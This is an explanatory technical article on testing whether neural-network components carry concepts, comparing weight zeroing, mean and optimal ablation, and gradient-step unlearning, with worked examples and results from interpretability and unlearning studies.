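# Zeroing weights or taking gradient steps: testing whether a model component carries a concept

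## Components, concepts and the two interventions

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights by trial and correction over a large body of examples, and a finished language model may have billions of them, all unlabelled. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of such a network do. They often ask whether a particular part carries a particular concept, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or the difference between a true answer and a false one.

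Inspecting a model component rarely shows whether it carries a concept, so researchers change the component and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Two interventions are simple enough to try on almost any component of any network. Researchers can set the component's weights to zero, which disables it, or take a small gradient step that changes the weights in a direction that makes the model worse at the concept. The two tests can disagree about the same component, partly because they affect the network differently and partly because "carries" covers at least three different claims.

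### One small layer

A network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and outputs another. A simple example is a layer with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. One neuron multiplies x₁ by a weight w₁, the other multiplies x₂ by a weight w₂, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting numbers are the neurons' activations, and their sum is the output y. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations depend on the input. In a real layer, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the results feed into further layers.

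Let w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. For the input (1, 0), the activations are 2 and 0, so y = 2. Suppose the right answer is 3. The loss measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, which here is (y − 3)² = 1. Language models usually train on a different loss, based on the probability the model assigned to the correct next word, but lower is better there too.

In their review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare weights to knobs. The gradient lists, for each knob, how fast the loss would rise or fall if you turned it up slightly. For w₁ it is 2(y − 3)x₁ = −2, so raising w₁ by a hundredth lowers the loss by about two hundredths. For w₂ it is zero, because x₂ is zero and changing w₂ therefore doesn't affect the output. Training lowers the loss by moving each weight against its gradient.

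The component is the part of the network under test. It can be as small as a single weight, like w₁ here. It can also be a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). Some researchers test a direction in a weight matrix, meaning a fixed pattern of change across many weights.

### From a concept to two datasets

An experimenter has to measure a concept such as "Paris" or "truthfulness" in a network indirectly, by collecting examples that stand for the concept (the target data) and others on which behaviour should stay the same (the other data), then choosing a score to compute on each set. Researchers who work on unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, call the two sets the forget set and the retain set.

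TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model can only know about these people if someone trained it on them, so the experimenter controls what it knows. The target data might be questions about twenty of the authors, and the other data questions about the rest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses CounterFact, a dataset in which each target is a single fact. The target is a prompt such as "Paris is located in", with paraphrases, and the other data include the same prompt about Marseille. Marseille is deliberately similar to Paris, so a change that affects the answer for Paris but not for Marseille has affected something fairly specific.

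The score is usually loss, accuracy or the probability of a given answer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, score a damaged model by how far its predictions depart from the intact model's, and mention comparing them with the correct answers only as an alternative. This makes sense if the aim is to explain what the model computes, including its mistakes. The two scores differ where the intact model was wrong.

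A dataset used to represent a concept always leaves part of it out, and an experiment in *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows how much. The researchers trained a model on ten facts about each of twenty invented authors from TOFU. They then took repeated gradient steps on the whole network to make the model worse at five of the ten facts about each author. After 60 steps, the average probability of the right answer had dropped from 0.995 to 0.312 on the targeted facts, but only to 0.624 on the five omitted facts about the same authors and 0.658 on questions about unrelated authors. The omitted facts were therefore affected about as much as the unrelated ones. Anyone who labelled the target data "what the model knows about this author" would have measured only the five questions in it.

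The opposite mistake, putting too much in the dataset, also causes damage. Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with five extra facts per author that the model had never seen. The memorised target facts ended at nearly the same value, 0.292, but the unrelated authors now fell to 0.412. This is probably because the gradient from unfamiliar material has no particular memory to act on and overlaps broadly with the gradient from everything else. Someone testing a component could therefore mistake collateral damage caused by the dataset for a property of the component.

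Datasets can also be too different from each other. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that the target data and other data in unlearning research often have nothing in common, which makes the results look better than they are. Its example of a harder case is a question about Botox as a treatment for migraine, which is ordinary medicine but closely related to knowledge about a biological weapon.

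The choice of examples even affects which concept an experimenter thinks she has found. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tests a method that labels neurons in image networks by the pictures that activate them most. Swapping one photo collection for another gave 69 of 123 neurons very different labels. Only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both the old and the new concept, so neurons that respond to two concepts explain few of the changes.

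### The two interventions

Write w for the component's weights and hold every other weight in the network fixed. Zeroing replaces w with 0:

w → 0

A gradient step moves w a short way along the gradient of the target loss:

w → w + ηg

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the target data with respect to the component's weights, and η (eta) is the step size, a small positive number. The plus sign means that the step raises the loss, whereas training subtracts the gradient to lower it. Many such steps, confined to one component and aimed at a chosen behaviour, make an optimised edit, which is much stronger than a single step.

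Zeroing a component's weights uses no data, so the experimenter does the same thing whether she is interested in Paris or in truthfulness. The concept matters only when she scores the result. (Many studies instead zero the component's output or replace it with another value, such as its average.) A gradient step depends on the concept, because different target data give a different g. The experimenter also controls the size of a gradient step by choosing η, whereas the size of the change from zeroing depends only on the weights' original values.

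In the small layer, the component is w₁. The target example is the input (1, 0) with right answer 3, as before. The other example is the input (1, 1), also with right answer 3. The layer outputs 2 + 1 = 3 for this input, so the loss on that example is 0.

| Change to w₁ | New w₁ | Target loss (was 1) | Other loss (was 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, η = 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 9 | 4 |

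Here the gradient step happens to move w₁ towards zero. If the right answer to the target example had been 1, the gradient would have been +2 and the step would have raised w₁ to 2.2, away from zero.

### Needing, changing and storing

Suppose someone wants to know which part of a record player holds a certain song. If she takes off the drive belt, the music stops, because the player needs the belt to play the song, but the belt doesn't hold the song. If she puts the belt back and turns up the speed dial, the song plays faster and at a higher pitch, but the dial doesn't hold the song either. The song is in the groove of the record. If she has a second copy, though, she can break the first and still play the song, so the first record isn't the only place that holds it.

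An experimenter with a neural network may likewise want to test any of these claims:

- The model needs the component for the concept.
- An experimenter can change the concept through the component.
- The component stores the concept, and nothing else in the network does.

The claim that a component stores a concept is the localisation claim, and it is much the strongest of the three. Zeroing a component's weights most directly tests whether the model needs that component for the concept, but it can miss this need if other components do the same job. A gradient step is evidence about whether the concept can be changed through the component. Neither result shows that the component stores the concept without further argument.

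People jump from the effect of removing a part to a conclusion about its function, and they did so long before neural networks. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory describes a radio that howls after someone removes a part. It would be silly to conclude that the part was a howl suppressor, because removing it leaves a different machine, in which the surviving parts work under new conditions. Gregory thought neurologists often forgot this when they reasoned from brain damage to function.

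It is a leap to infer that a component stores a concept because editing the component changes the model's behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe the usual method, which is to find a candidate location by some rule of thumb, edit the model there, and count the expected change in behaviour as evidence that the location encodes the concept. They argue that a successful edit is little or no evidence of this.

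### Target effect, side effect and selectivity

The target effect of an intervention is the change in loss or accuracy on the target data. The side effect is the same change on the other data. In terms of loss, with T for the target data and O for the other data:

target effect = L_T(after) − L_T(before)

side effect = L_O(after) − L_O(before)

Selectivity is how large the target effect is compared with the side effect. Kim and colleagues subtract the side effect from the target effect, to separate real forgetting of the target from a general decline of the model. Dividing the target effect by the side effect is just as natural, but the two measures can rank the interventions differently. In the small layer, the gradient step has a target effect of 0.44 and a side effect of 0.04, while zeroing has effects of 8 and 4. Zeroing is ten times as selective if we subtract (4 against 0.40), but the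 gradient step is more selective if we divide (11 against 2).

Both rows concern the same weight, so neither comparison can reveal much about location. The ratios differ because the weight changes by different amounts. For this layer the ratio is 1 + 1/η, so an experimenter can make it arbitrarily large by shrinking the step. At η = 1 the step lands exactly on w₁ = 0 and the ratio drops to 2, the same as for zeroing. The example is extreme because the other loss starts at its minimum, where tiny changes to the weight barely increase it. But comparing a small step with complete removal has this problem in real networks too.

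It is fairer to match the target effects before comparing side effects. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) does this when comparing places to edit. It scales each edit until the promoted concept shows up equally strongly in the output, then compares how far the model's predictions shift at positions where the edited unit is inactive. Even then, side effects can only be estimated from a sample of inputs. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) defines the ideal as agreement with the unedited model on every input outside the scope of the edit, and acknowledges that there may be infinitely many such inputs.

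Leaving out the side effect altogether is worse. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the chip from an early video game console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. A researcher who had tested only Donkey Kong would have found 1,560 transistors with the largest possible target effect, even though none of them was specific to that game.

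Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors are perfectly selective by the measures above, but Jonas and Kording call the finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", since transistors implement simple operations such as addition and aren't specific to any game. Three games were too few to reveal this. A localisation claim therefore requires selectivity but isn't established by it, and the value of selectivity depends on how varied the other data are.

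To test the "and nothing else does" part of the claim, the experimenter also repeats the intervention at other components with the same target data. Hase and colleagues did this with ROME, a method that writes a new fact into the weights of a single layer. They measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability each edit achieved. The average was 99% at layer 6 of the language model GPT-J, the method's default layer, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

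## What zeroing a component does to a model

In the small layer above, setting w₁ to zero removes the product w₁x₁ from the output. For the input (1, 0), the output falls from 2 to 0. For (0, 1), the product was already zero, so the output stays at 1. The same change therefore affects the output for only some inputs. Language models are more complicated because many later layers compute from the damaged layer's output.

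### Following the change through the network

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks (groups of neurons that process one token at a time) read the stream and add their outputs to it:

new stream = old stream + component's output

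Each component only adds to the residual stream, so setting its output to zero is equivalent to deleting it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this fact to shrink models in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*. Zeroing one neuron removes a smaller piece. The neuron adds its activation multiplied by its fixed outgoing weights, so zeroing it removes that product wherever the neuron was active.

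Later components then read an altered stream and add altered outputs. By the last layer, the stream differs from the original by the missing output plus the changes in all these later outputs. Some of these changes may compensate for the missing output, if other components do the same job (redundancy), and some may make the damage worse.

Normalisation spreads the change further. Before a component reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the numbers to a standard size, often by dividing each one by their root mean square. Suppose the stream is (7, 1, 1, 1) and an earlier component contributed 6 of the 7. The root mean square is √13, or about 3.6, so the next component receives roughly (1.94, 0.28, 0.28, 0.28). If we zero the earlier component, the stream becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), which normalisation leaves unchanged because its root mean square is 1. The last three numbers the next component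 receives have more than tripled, although the zeroed component added nothing to them. The more a component contributes to the size of the stream, the more its removal magnifies everything else.

### Weights, activations and the right place to cut

There is more than one way to zero a neuron, and not all of them have the same effect. A neuron has incoming weights, usually a bias (a constant that it adds to its weighted sum), and outgoing weights. Zeroing the outgoing weights has the same effect as zeroing the activation, because both remove the same products from every later sum. Zeroing only the incoming weights leaves the bias, so a neuron with a bias of 0.5 would still have an activation of 0.5 on every input. Silencing the neuron from the input side also requires zeroing the bias.

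Zeroing is easier to get wrong with attention heads. A head's query and key weights determine how much it draws from each token, and its value and output weights determine what it copies. Zeroing the value weights and their bias makes the head's output zero, but zeroing the query weights and their bias only makes its attention scores equal. The head then takes a plain average over all the tokens it can attend to and still writes the result into the residual stream.

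The two kinds of zeroing also differ in scope. A zeroed weight stays at zero for every token of every input, but an experimenter can zero activations at a single token of a single prompt while the model runs. Zeroing a head's output everywhere has the same result as zeroing its output weights.

In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use in experiments, each layer has twelve heads. The layer joins their outputs end to end into one list and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. Each head has its own slice of the list before this multiplication, but afterward every number can depend on all twelve heads.

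Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that zeroed the slice after the projection. She compared it with zeroing before the projection, for all 144 heads, on a simple copying task. The model was given four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. The two sets of head effects had a correlation of 0.057, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001. The faulty program was easy to write, and it still produced a complete ranking of heads, so a user couldn't have detected the error from its output.

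### Why zero is an arbitrary reference point

Even with the cut in the right place, zero is a peculiar thing to put there. We can split a component's output a(x) on an input x into its average over many inputs, μ, and the deviation from that average:

a(x) = μ + d(x)

Only d(x) carries information to later layers about which input the model is processing. The constant μ acts like a bias, and training has adjusted the later layers to it. Zeroing the component removes both, so when a researcher uses zeroing to test whether the component supplies information about Paris, the effect she measures may come mostly from removing μ rather than d(x).

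Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the clearest case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, they found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in the residual stream for a short sentence were enormous, with the largest about 10,000 times the median. Setting these activations to zero at the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss on text; lower is better) from 5.47 to a value too large for the computer to represent. Average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized activations didn't reduce performance.

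When Sun and colleagues instead set the huge activations to their average values, computed from 100 other texts, perplexity was 5.47 again and accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these activations being large, but it hardly matters whether they vary with the input. The damage from zeroing them is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they contain something vital. Zeroing them also greatly magnifies the normalisation effect described above, because they account for most of the size of the stream at the tokens where they occur.

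Most components are less extreme, and for some of them zero reasonably approximates the average. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) compares zeroing and mean replacement for units that respond to grammar. In five of seven models, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, but the correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. The five models had average activations very close to zero, while GPT-2's were often well away from it.

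The near-perfect agreement is less reassuring because the experiment replaced every unit's value with a single average taken over all units in all layers. In the five models this average was around a ten-thousandth or less, so using it was practically the same as setting the unit to zero. A separate average for each unit would be a stricter comparison.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model", since there's no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. Zero can also give later layers inputs unlike any from training. Those layers may then produce erratic outputs, which an experimenter can easily mistake for the loss of whatever the component was supposed to do.

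### Mean, resample and optimal ablation

Ablation means disabling a component, and the alternatives to zero ablation replace the component's output with something other than zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses its output on a different, randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation, introduced by Li and Janson, uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

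Suppose a component's output is 2 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half. The rest of the network passes this output on unchanged, and the loss is the squared difference between the network's output and its original output.

| Replacement | Value | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 |
| Resample | 2 or 4 at random | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 |
| Optimal | 3 | 1 |

Mean ablation produces an average squared error of 1, which is the output's variance, a measure of how much it changes with the input. Zeroing produces an error of 10, the variance plus the square of the output's average (9), so nine tenths of its effect comes from deleting a constant. Resampling produces an error of 2, twice the variance, because the replacement also varies randomly. In this example, the mean is the constant replacement with the smallest error, but that may not be true in a real network, where later layers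 do more than pass the value on.

Li and Janson define the effect of an ablation as the ablation loss gap:

Δ = P(ablated model) − P(intact model)

P is the average loss on the chosen task, measured against the intact model's predictions. Here, a component counts as removed only if its replacement is independent of the input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all meet this condition, so each removes all the information the component supplied about the input.

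These ablations all remove the same information but give different gaps. Li and Janson attribute this to two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used, while spoofing inserts false information. For example, a value resampled from a sentence about Rome may cause later layers to process a sentence about Paris partly as one about Rome. The inserted value may also clash with everything else in the stream and lead to a state that never arose in training. An importance score should measure deletion, so the experimenter wants as little spoofing as possible.

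Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the component's output, and let a*, the least harmful constant, be the value that makes g smallest. Zero and the mean are particular choices of a. Resampling draws a at random, so its average loss is an average of values of g, which can't be lower than the smallest value. No replacement that ignores the input can therefore give a smaller gap than a*. If zeroing gives a larger gap, the excess can't be due to lost information, because replacing the output with a* removes just as much. Some spoofing may remain even with a*, since there may be no completely neutral value.

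There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation produced a gap 11.1% as large as zeroing did, 17.7% as large as resampling did and 33.0% as large as mean ablation did. By their argument, almost nine tenths of the typical effect of zeroing was unrelated to the information in the component.

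The choice of ablation method also changed how components ranked. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the ranking from a more careful intervention, in which they replaced a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.590 for zeroing.

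Optimal and mean ablation can miss a component's contribution when the target data are narrow. If every example has the answer "Paris" and one MLP block adds the same Paris pattern to the stream each time, the block's average output over those examples is that pattern. Mean ablation therefore restores it, and the optimal constant must do at least as well, so both give a gap near zero for a block that supplies the answer, whereas zeroing would detect its contribution. Li and Janson compute both constants from the task's own inputs. This suits their sentences, where the right name varies, but for a single fact the experimenter should take the average over inputs where the fact doesn't come up.

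### When the replacement changes the conclusion

A smaller gap does not always change the conclusion. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tests GPT-2 small on recalling facts and finds that the MLP block in the first layer has the largest effect under both zero and mean ablation, though the size of the effect differs. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar robustness in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. It tests whether neurons linked to one subject area matter mainly for that area. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on their own area and by 0.7 points on the others, so the contrast did not depend on using a gentler replacement than zeroing.

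The choice of ablation method matters more when the experimenter removes most of the network. Researchers do this to test a circuit, a small set of components thought to suffice for a task, by keeping it and ablating the rest. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that zero, mean and resample ablation agree to within seven percentage points when the experiment removes the components that a prediction needs. When it keeps only those components, the prediction survives in 33% of cases if zeros replace the rest, and in 3% if resampled values do. The higher rate under zeroing is misleading because zeroing also deletes the components that were counteracting the prediction.

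Zeroing can also make a circuit look worse. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) zeroed between 71% and 95% of the connections in a range of models, and accuracy in the larger ones fell below 0.4%. With resampled values, circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model but disappeared under both zero and mean ablation, so it evidently depended on the resampled values and didn't show that the circuits had specialised.

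In an informal experiment from 2026, zeroing an attention head and replacing its output with its mean had opposite effects on a feature. The experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. One feature became active at the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing head 3 in the same layer cut the feature's activity by 57%, compared with 12% for head 6, suggesting that head 3 drove the feature. But replacing head 3's output with its mean (mean ablation) raised the feature's activity by 7%, and mean ablation of any head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

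Both results can be right. Head 3's average output may help keep the feature active while its variation between inputs does not. Zeroing would then remove this constant contribution, and mean ablation would preserve it. But the head could still respond to repeats. The experimenter computed the mean from the test sequences, which all contained a repeat, so the mean would include part of any such response. A mean over ordinary text would have been more informative.

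The experiment covered one layer of one model and didn't try resampling. The methods did agree in at least one case. When the experimenter ablated head 6, both methods reduced a different feature, one active in parallel or repeated phrasing, by about 30%.

### One weight that wrecks a language model

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, and the model could no longer write intelligible text. They called such a weight a super weight. For comparison, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights in the model.

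| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 |

The super weight lies in an early MLP block, where it helps to produce one of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues described. That activation persists through the later layers at the same position and almost the same size, whatever the prompt. Zeroing the weight shrinks the activation by 75% and shifts the model's predictions towards the most common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. With the weight zeroed, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

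Yu and colleagues then zeroed the weight but restored the massive activation by hand. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so losing the activation explains a good part of the damage, but less than half.

Suppose an experimenter with target data about Paris had zeroed this weight. The target effect would have been enormous, but the model needs this weight to answer questions about anything. Like the transistors whose removal stopped all three video games, the weight isn't specific to the target, so the result is no evidence of where the model stores facts about Paris.

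Other researchers have reproduced the damage. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, zeroed known super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in all of them. A model that can no longer write an answer can often still pick the best of four, so the measured damage depends on the score used. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

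Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two weights of greatest magnitude in five other models and saw no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the evidence is weak. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and their Llama-7B super weight isn't the largest weight in the model. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by magnitude may miss the critical positions. Their experiment does show that a large weight need not be important. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes the same fragility in bigger units. It reports that removing a handful of "experts", sub-networks that the model switches on for only some tokens, cripples the whole model.

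Super weights also show that training the weights a model depends on most may not improve it. Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on the science questions, changing only 4,096 super weight positions. Accuracy fell from 60.65% to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen positions in the same kind of weight matrix, accuracy rose to 64.18%. The random comparison was a single run, but the difference is very large.

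### Telling a specific effect from general damage

Zeroing a head or group of heads can cause the same confusion as zeroing a super weight. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) zeroed a few heads identified using trivia questions, in a 1.5-billion-weight model trained for step-by-step reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 66.2% to 0, and it also scored 0 on the three other reasoning tests. In the 7-billion-weight version, zeroing the trivia heads lowered the competition score only slightly, from 81.9% to 79.5%, and raised the scores on two of the other tests. The heads zeroed in the small model probably included some that it needs for everything, since it's hard to believe that mathematics depends on trivia in the small model and not in the large one.

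In her audit of GPT-2 small, Huang divided 200 copying examples into two halves. She chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, then measured them again on the second to guard against heads that qualified by luck. She scored the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy because the intact model got 99.5% of the examples right, and zeroing a head could greatly reduce its confidence without changing any answers. Zeroing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, cutting the probability of the right word by about a third.

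She then drew 1,000 random groups of five heads. Their average effect was 0.029, and no group matched the chosen five. Four of those five were in the first two layers, so the result might only have shown that early layers are fragile. She therefore drew another 1,000 groups with the same number of heads from each layer, excluding the chosen ones. Their average effect was 0.051, and again no group came close. The chosen heads matter more for copying than other heads in the same layers.

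It is much less clear whether these heads matter specifically for copying. Huang measured the effect of zeroing the same heads on simple addition and subtracted it from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random groups, but 7.8% of random groups had a difference at least as large as the chosen heads'. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the chosen heads' difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random groups matched or exceeded it. The evidence for specificity was far stronger on DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 and none of the 1,000 random groups reached it. Huang used only zeroing in all these tests, so some of the effect may come from the loss of the heads' constant output, even on DistilGPT2.

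## What a gradient step on a component does to a model

Unlike zeroing, a gradient step targets the concept from the start. But it also involves choices that zeroing doesn't, and each can change the result.

### The procedure

1. Choose a loss that rises as the model gets worse at the concept. Measure the loss on the target data and on the other data.
2. Compute the gradient of the target loss for every weight, averaged over the target data.
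3. Keep only the entries that belong to the component and set the rest to zero. Call the result g.
4. Choose a step size η.
5. Add ηg to the weights.
6. Measure both losses again. The differences are the target effect and the side effect.
7. Restore the original weights before testing another component.

If the component is a direction in a weight matrix, the experimenter keeps only the part of the gradient along that direction. She should also measure the target effect on paraphrases that didn't contribute to the gradient, because a step can make the model worse at answering one wording of a question about a fact but still able to answer another.

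### What the loss function rewards

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are "Paris", with a logit of 2, and "Rome", with a logit of 0. The probability of "Paris" is then 0.88. It falls to 0.5 if the logit for "Paris" drops to 0 or if the logit for "Rome" rises to 2. The usual loss rises by the same amount in both cases, even though the logit for "Paris" doesn't change in the second.

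Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, point out that unlearning can lower an unwanted token's probability by boosting other tokens. They tried a loss based only on the unwanted token's logit relative to the average logit. It sometimes worked better than the usual loss, but not reliably across datasets.

The loss also determines which ability the step weakens. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) lowered the logits of hazardous answers in Llama-3.1-8B. The model stopped recalling the answers but could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Losses that target the model's internal activations removed both abilities.

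A loss on activations can also fall without the original signal being removed. One common loss measures the cosine similarity between the current and original activations, which depends only on the angle between them. If the original activation is (1, 0), adding (0, 3) gives (1, 3) and cuts the cosine from 1 to 0.32, but leaves the original signal intact. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, stays at 1. When Sondej and Yang replaced the cosine with the dot product, the same amount of unlearning disrupted the model much less.

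### Step size, normalisation and stopping

For a small step, the target loss rises by about η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient g (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If one component's gradient is twice as long as another's, the same η moves the first component twice as far along a slope twice as steep, so the loss rises four times as much. If the experimenter normalises the step by dividing g by its length, both components move the same distance, and the loss rises only twice as much for the first as for the second.

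Those two conventions rank components in the same order, but a third, which moves each component by a fixed fraction of its weights' length, may not. Suppose component A has a gradient of length 2 and weights of length 1, while B has a gradient of length 1 and weights of length 5. A has the larger effect if both move the same distance, but if both move by 1% of their weights' length, B moves five times as far and has the larger effect. An experimenter who ranks components by gradient steps therefore has to say which convention she used.

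Normalisation matters in longer runs too, because gradients tend to shrink as unlearning proceeds. Sondej and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight model to get worse at Python code, then trained it on Python again to see how much it recovered. The final loss on Python was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 when they divided all the gradients by one overall length. Testing components one at a time with steps of equal length normalises each part of the model separately, which Sondej and colleagues caution may inflate gradients that were small for good reason.

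An experimenter who takes many steps, or searches for one large step, also needs a rule for when to stop. They can stop when the model has lost the target and compare side effects, or stop when the side effect reaches a limit and compare target effects. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) used the second rule in *RepSelect*, stopping each method when the edited model's predictions on Wikipedia text had diverged from the original's by 0.01 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

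The limit on how much the loss may rise can determine whether a method appears to work. Sondej and Yang stopped their own method when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, none of the established methods they tested reduced accuracy on hazardous questions by more than one percentage point, so they allowed those methods a 3% rise instead.

### Moving weights without deleting anything

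Suppose a neuron helps to produce the answer "Paris". It receives an input of 1 through an incoming weight of 1, so its activation is 1. Its outgoing weight to the logit for "Paris" is 2, its outgoing weight to the logit for "Rome" is 0, and nothing else affects either logit. One gradient step with η = 1 changes all three weights:

| Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming | 1 | 0.76 |
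| Outgoing, to "Paris" | 2 | 1.88 |
| Outgoing, to "Rome" | 0 | 0.12 |

The step lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.88 to 0.79. The neuron now responds less to its input, adds less to "Paris", and adds something to "Rome" for the first time. The size of each change is proportional to how fast that change raises the loss, and none of them removes anything. Zeroing the neuron would have lowered the probability of "Paris" to 0.5, but it couldn't have created the connection to "Rome".

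In a real model there are many more ways to make "Paris" less likely. Sondej and Yang note that the model could lose the fact itself, the meaning of "capital", or the rule that an answer follows "is". The gradient combines whichever of these changes raise the loss fastest, so a step can also disturb closely related facts.

Repeated steps may eventually lower the incoming weight so far that the neuron switches off. Its gradient is then zero, like that of w₂ in the small layer, so further steps can't change its weights. Its outgoing weights remain, so it would push towards "Paris" again if later training switched it back on. Sondej and colleagues suspect, but didn't test directly, that ordinary unlearning often leaves unwanted abilities dormant in this way.

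A gradient step can therefore miss a component that matters only for behaviour the model isn't currently showing. In *RepSelect*, Sondej and colleagues first train a small add-on that makes the model show the behaviour, then compute the gradient with the add-on in place. Leaving out the add-on made little difference for hazardous knowledge, which the models show readily, but it reduced the unlearning gain by 14% to 66% for facts about real people, sycophancy and answers that encourage cruelty to animals.

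### SLUG: one gradient, one layer

Single Layer Unlearning Gradient (SLUG) computes the gradient once and changes a single layer. Cai, Tan and Asif (2025), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, used it to stop CLIP recognising a named person. The model turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and scores how well a picture matches a caption by the cosine similarity of their lists. The target data were 1,000 to 6,000 captioned photos of the person, and the other data were about 7,900 assorted captioned images.

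The target loss is one minus the cosine similarity between each photo and its caption, so raising it pulls the person's face and name apart. CLIP's own training loss, which also compares each picture with the wrong captions, was ineffective as a target loss. (The published update formula subtracts the gradient, which would lower the target loss, but the stated objective is to raise it.)

SLUG gives every layer two scores:

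importance = ‖g_T‖ / ‖w‖

alignment = cos(g_T, g_O)

Here w is the layer's weights, g_T is the gradient of the target loss for those weights, and g_O is the gradient of the loss on the other data. A step of size η changes the layer's weights by a fraction equal to η times the layer's importance. Alignment predicts how the step affects the loss on the other data. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that raises the target loss also raises the other loss, but if they are at right angles, a small step should barely change the other loss.

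SLUG shortlists every layer that no other layer beats on both scores. For each of these, it starts with a small step size and doubles it until the model no longer recognises the person in any of the test photos, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest step that was too small and the smallest that worked. After ten trials, it keeps the step that gives the lowest accuracy on the person, breaking ties by the highest accuracy on other images. It picks the final layer by the same rule.

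Cai and colleagues compared this choice of layer with several alternatives, using five target people. They measured the side effect on ImageNet, which contains photos of everyday objects and animals, and on CelebA, which contains celebrity photos. The unedited model scored 60.12% on ImageNet and 61.38% on CelebA.

| Layers changed | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SLUG's choice | 59.96% | 58.32% |
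| All layers | 59.70% | 53.74% |
| All shortlisted layers | 59.92% | 51.64% |
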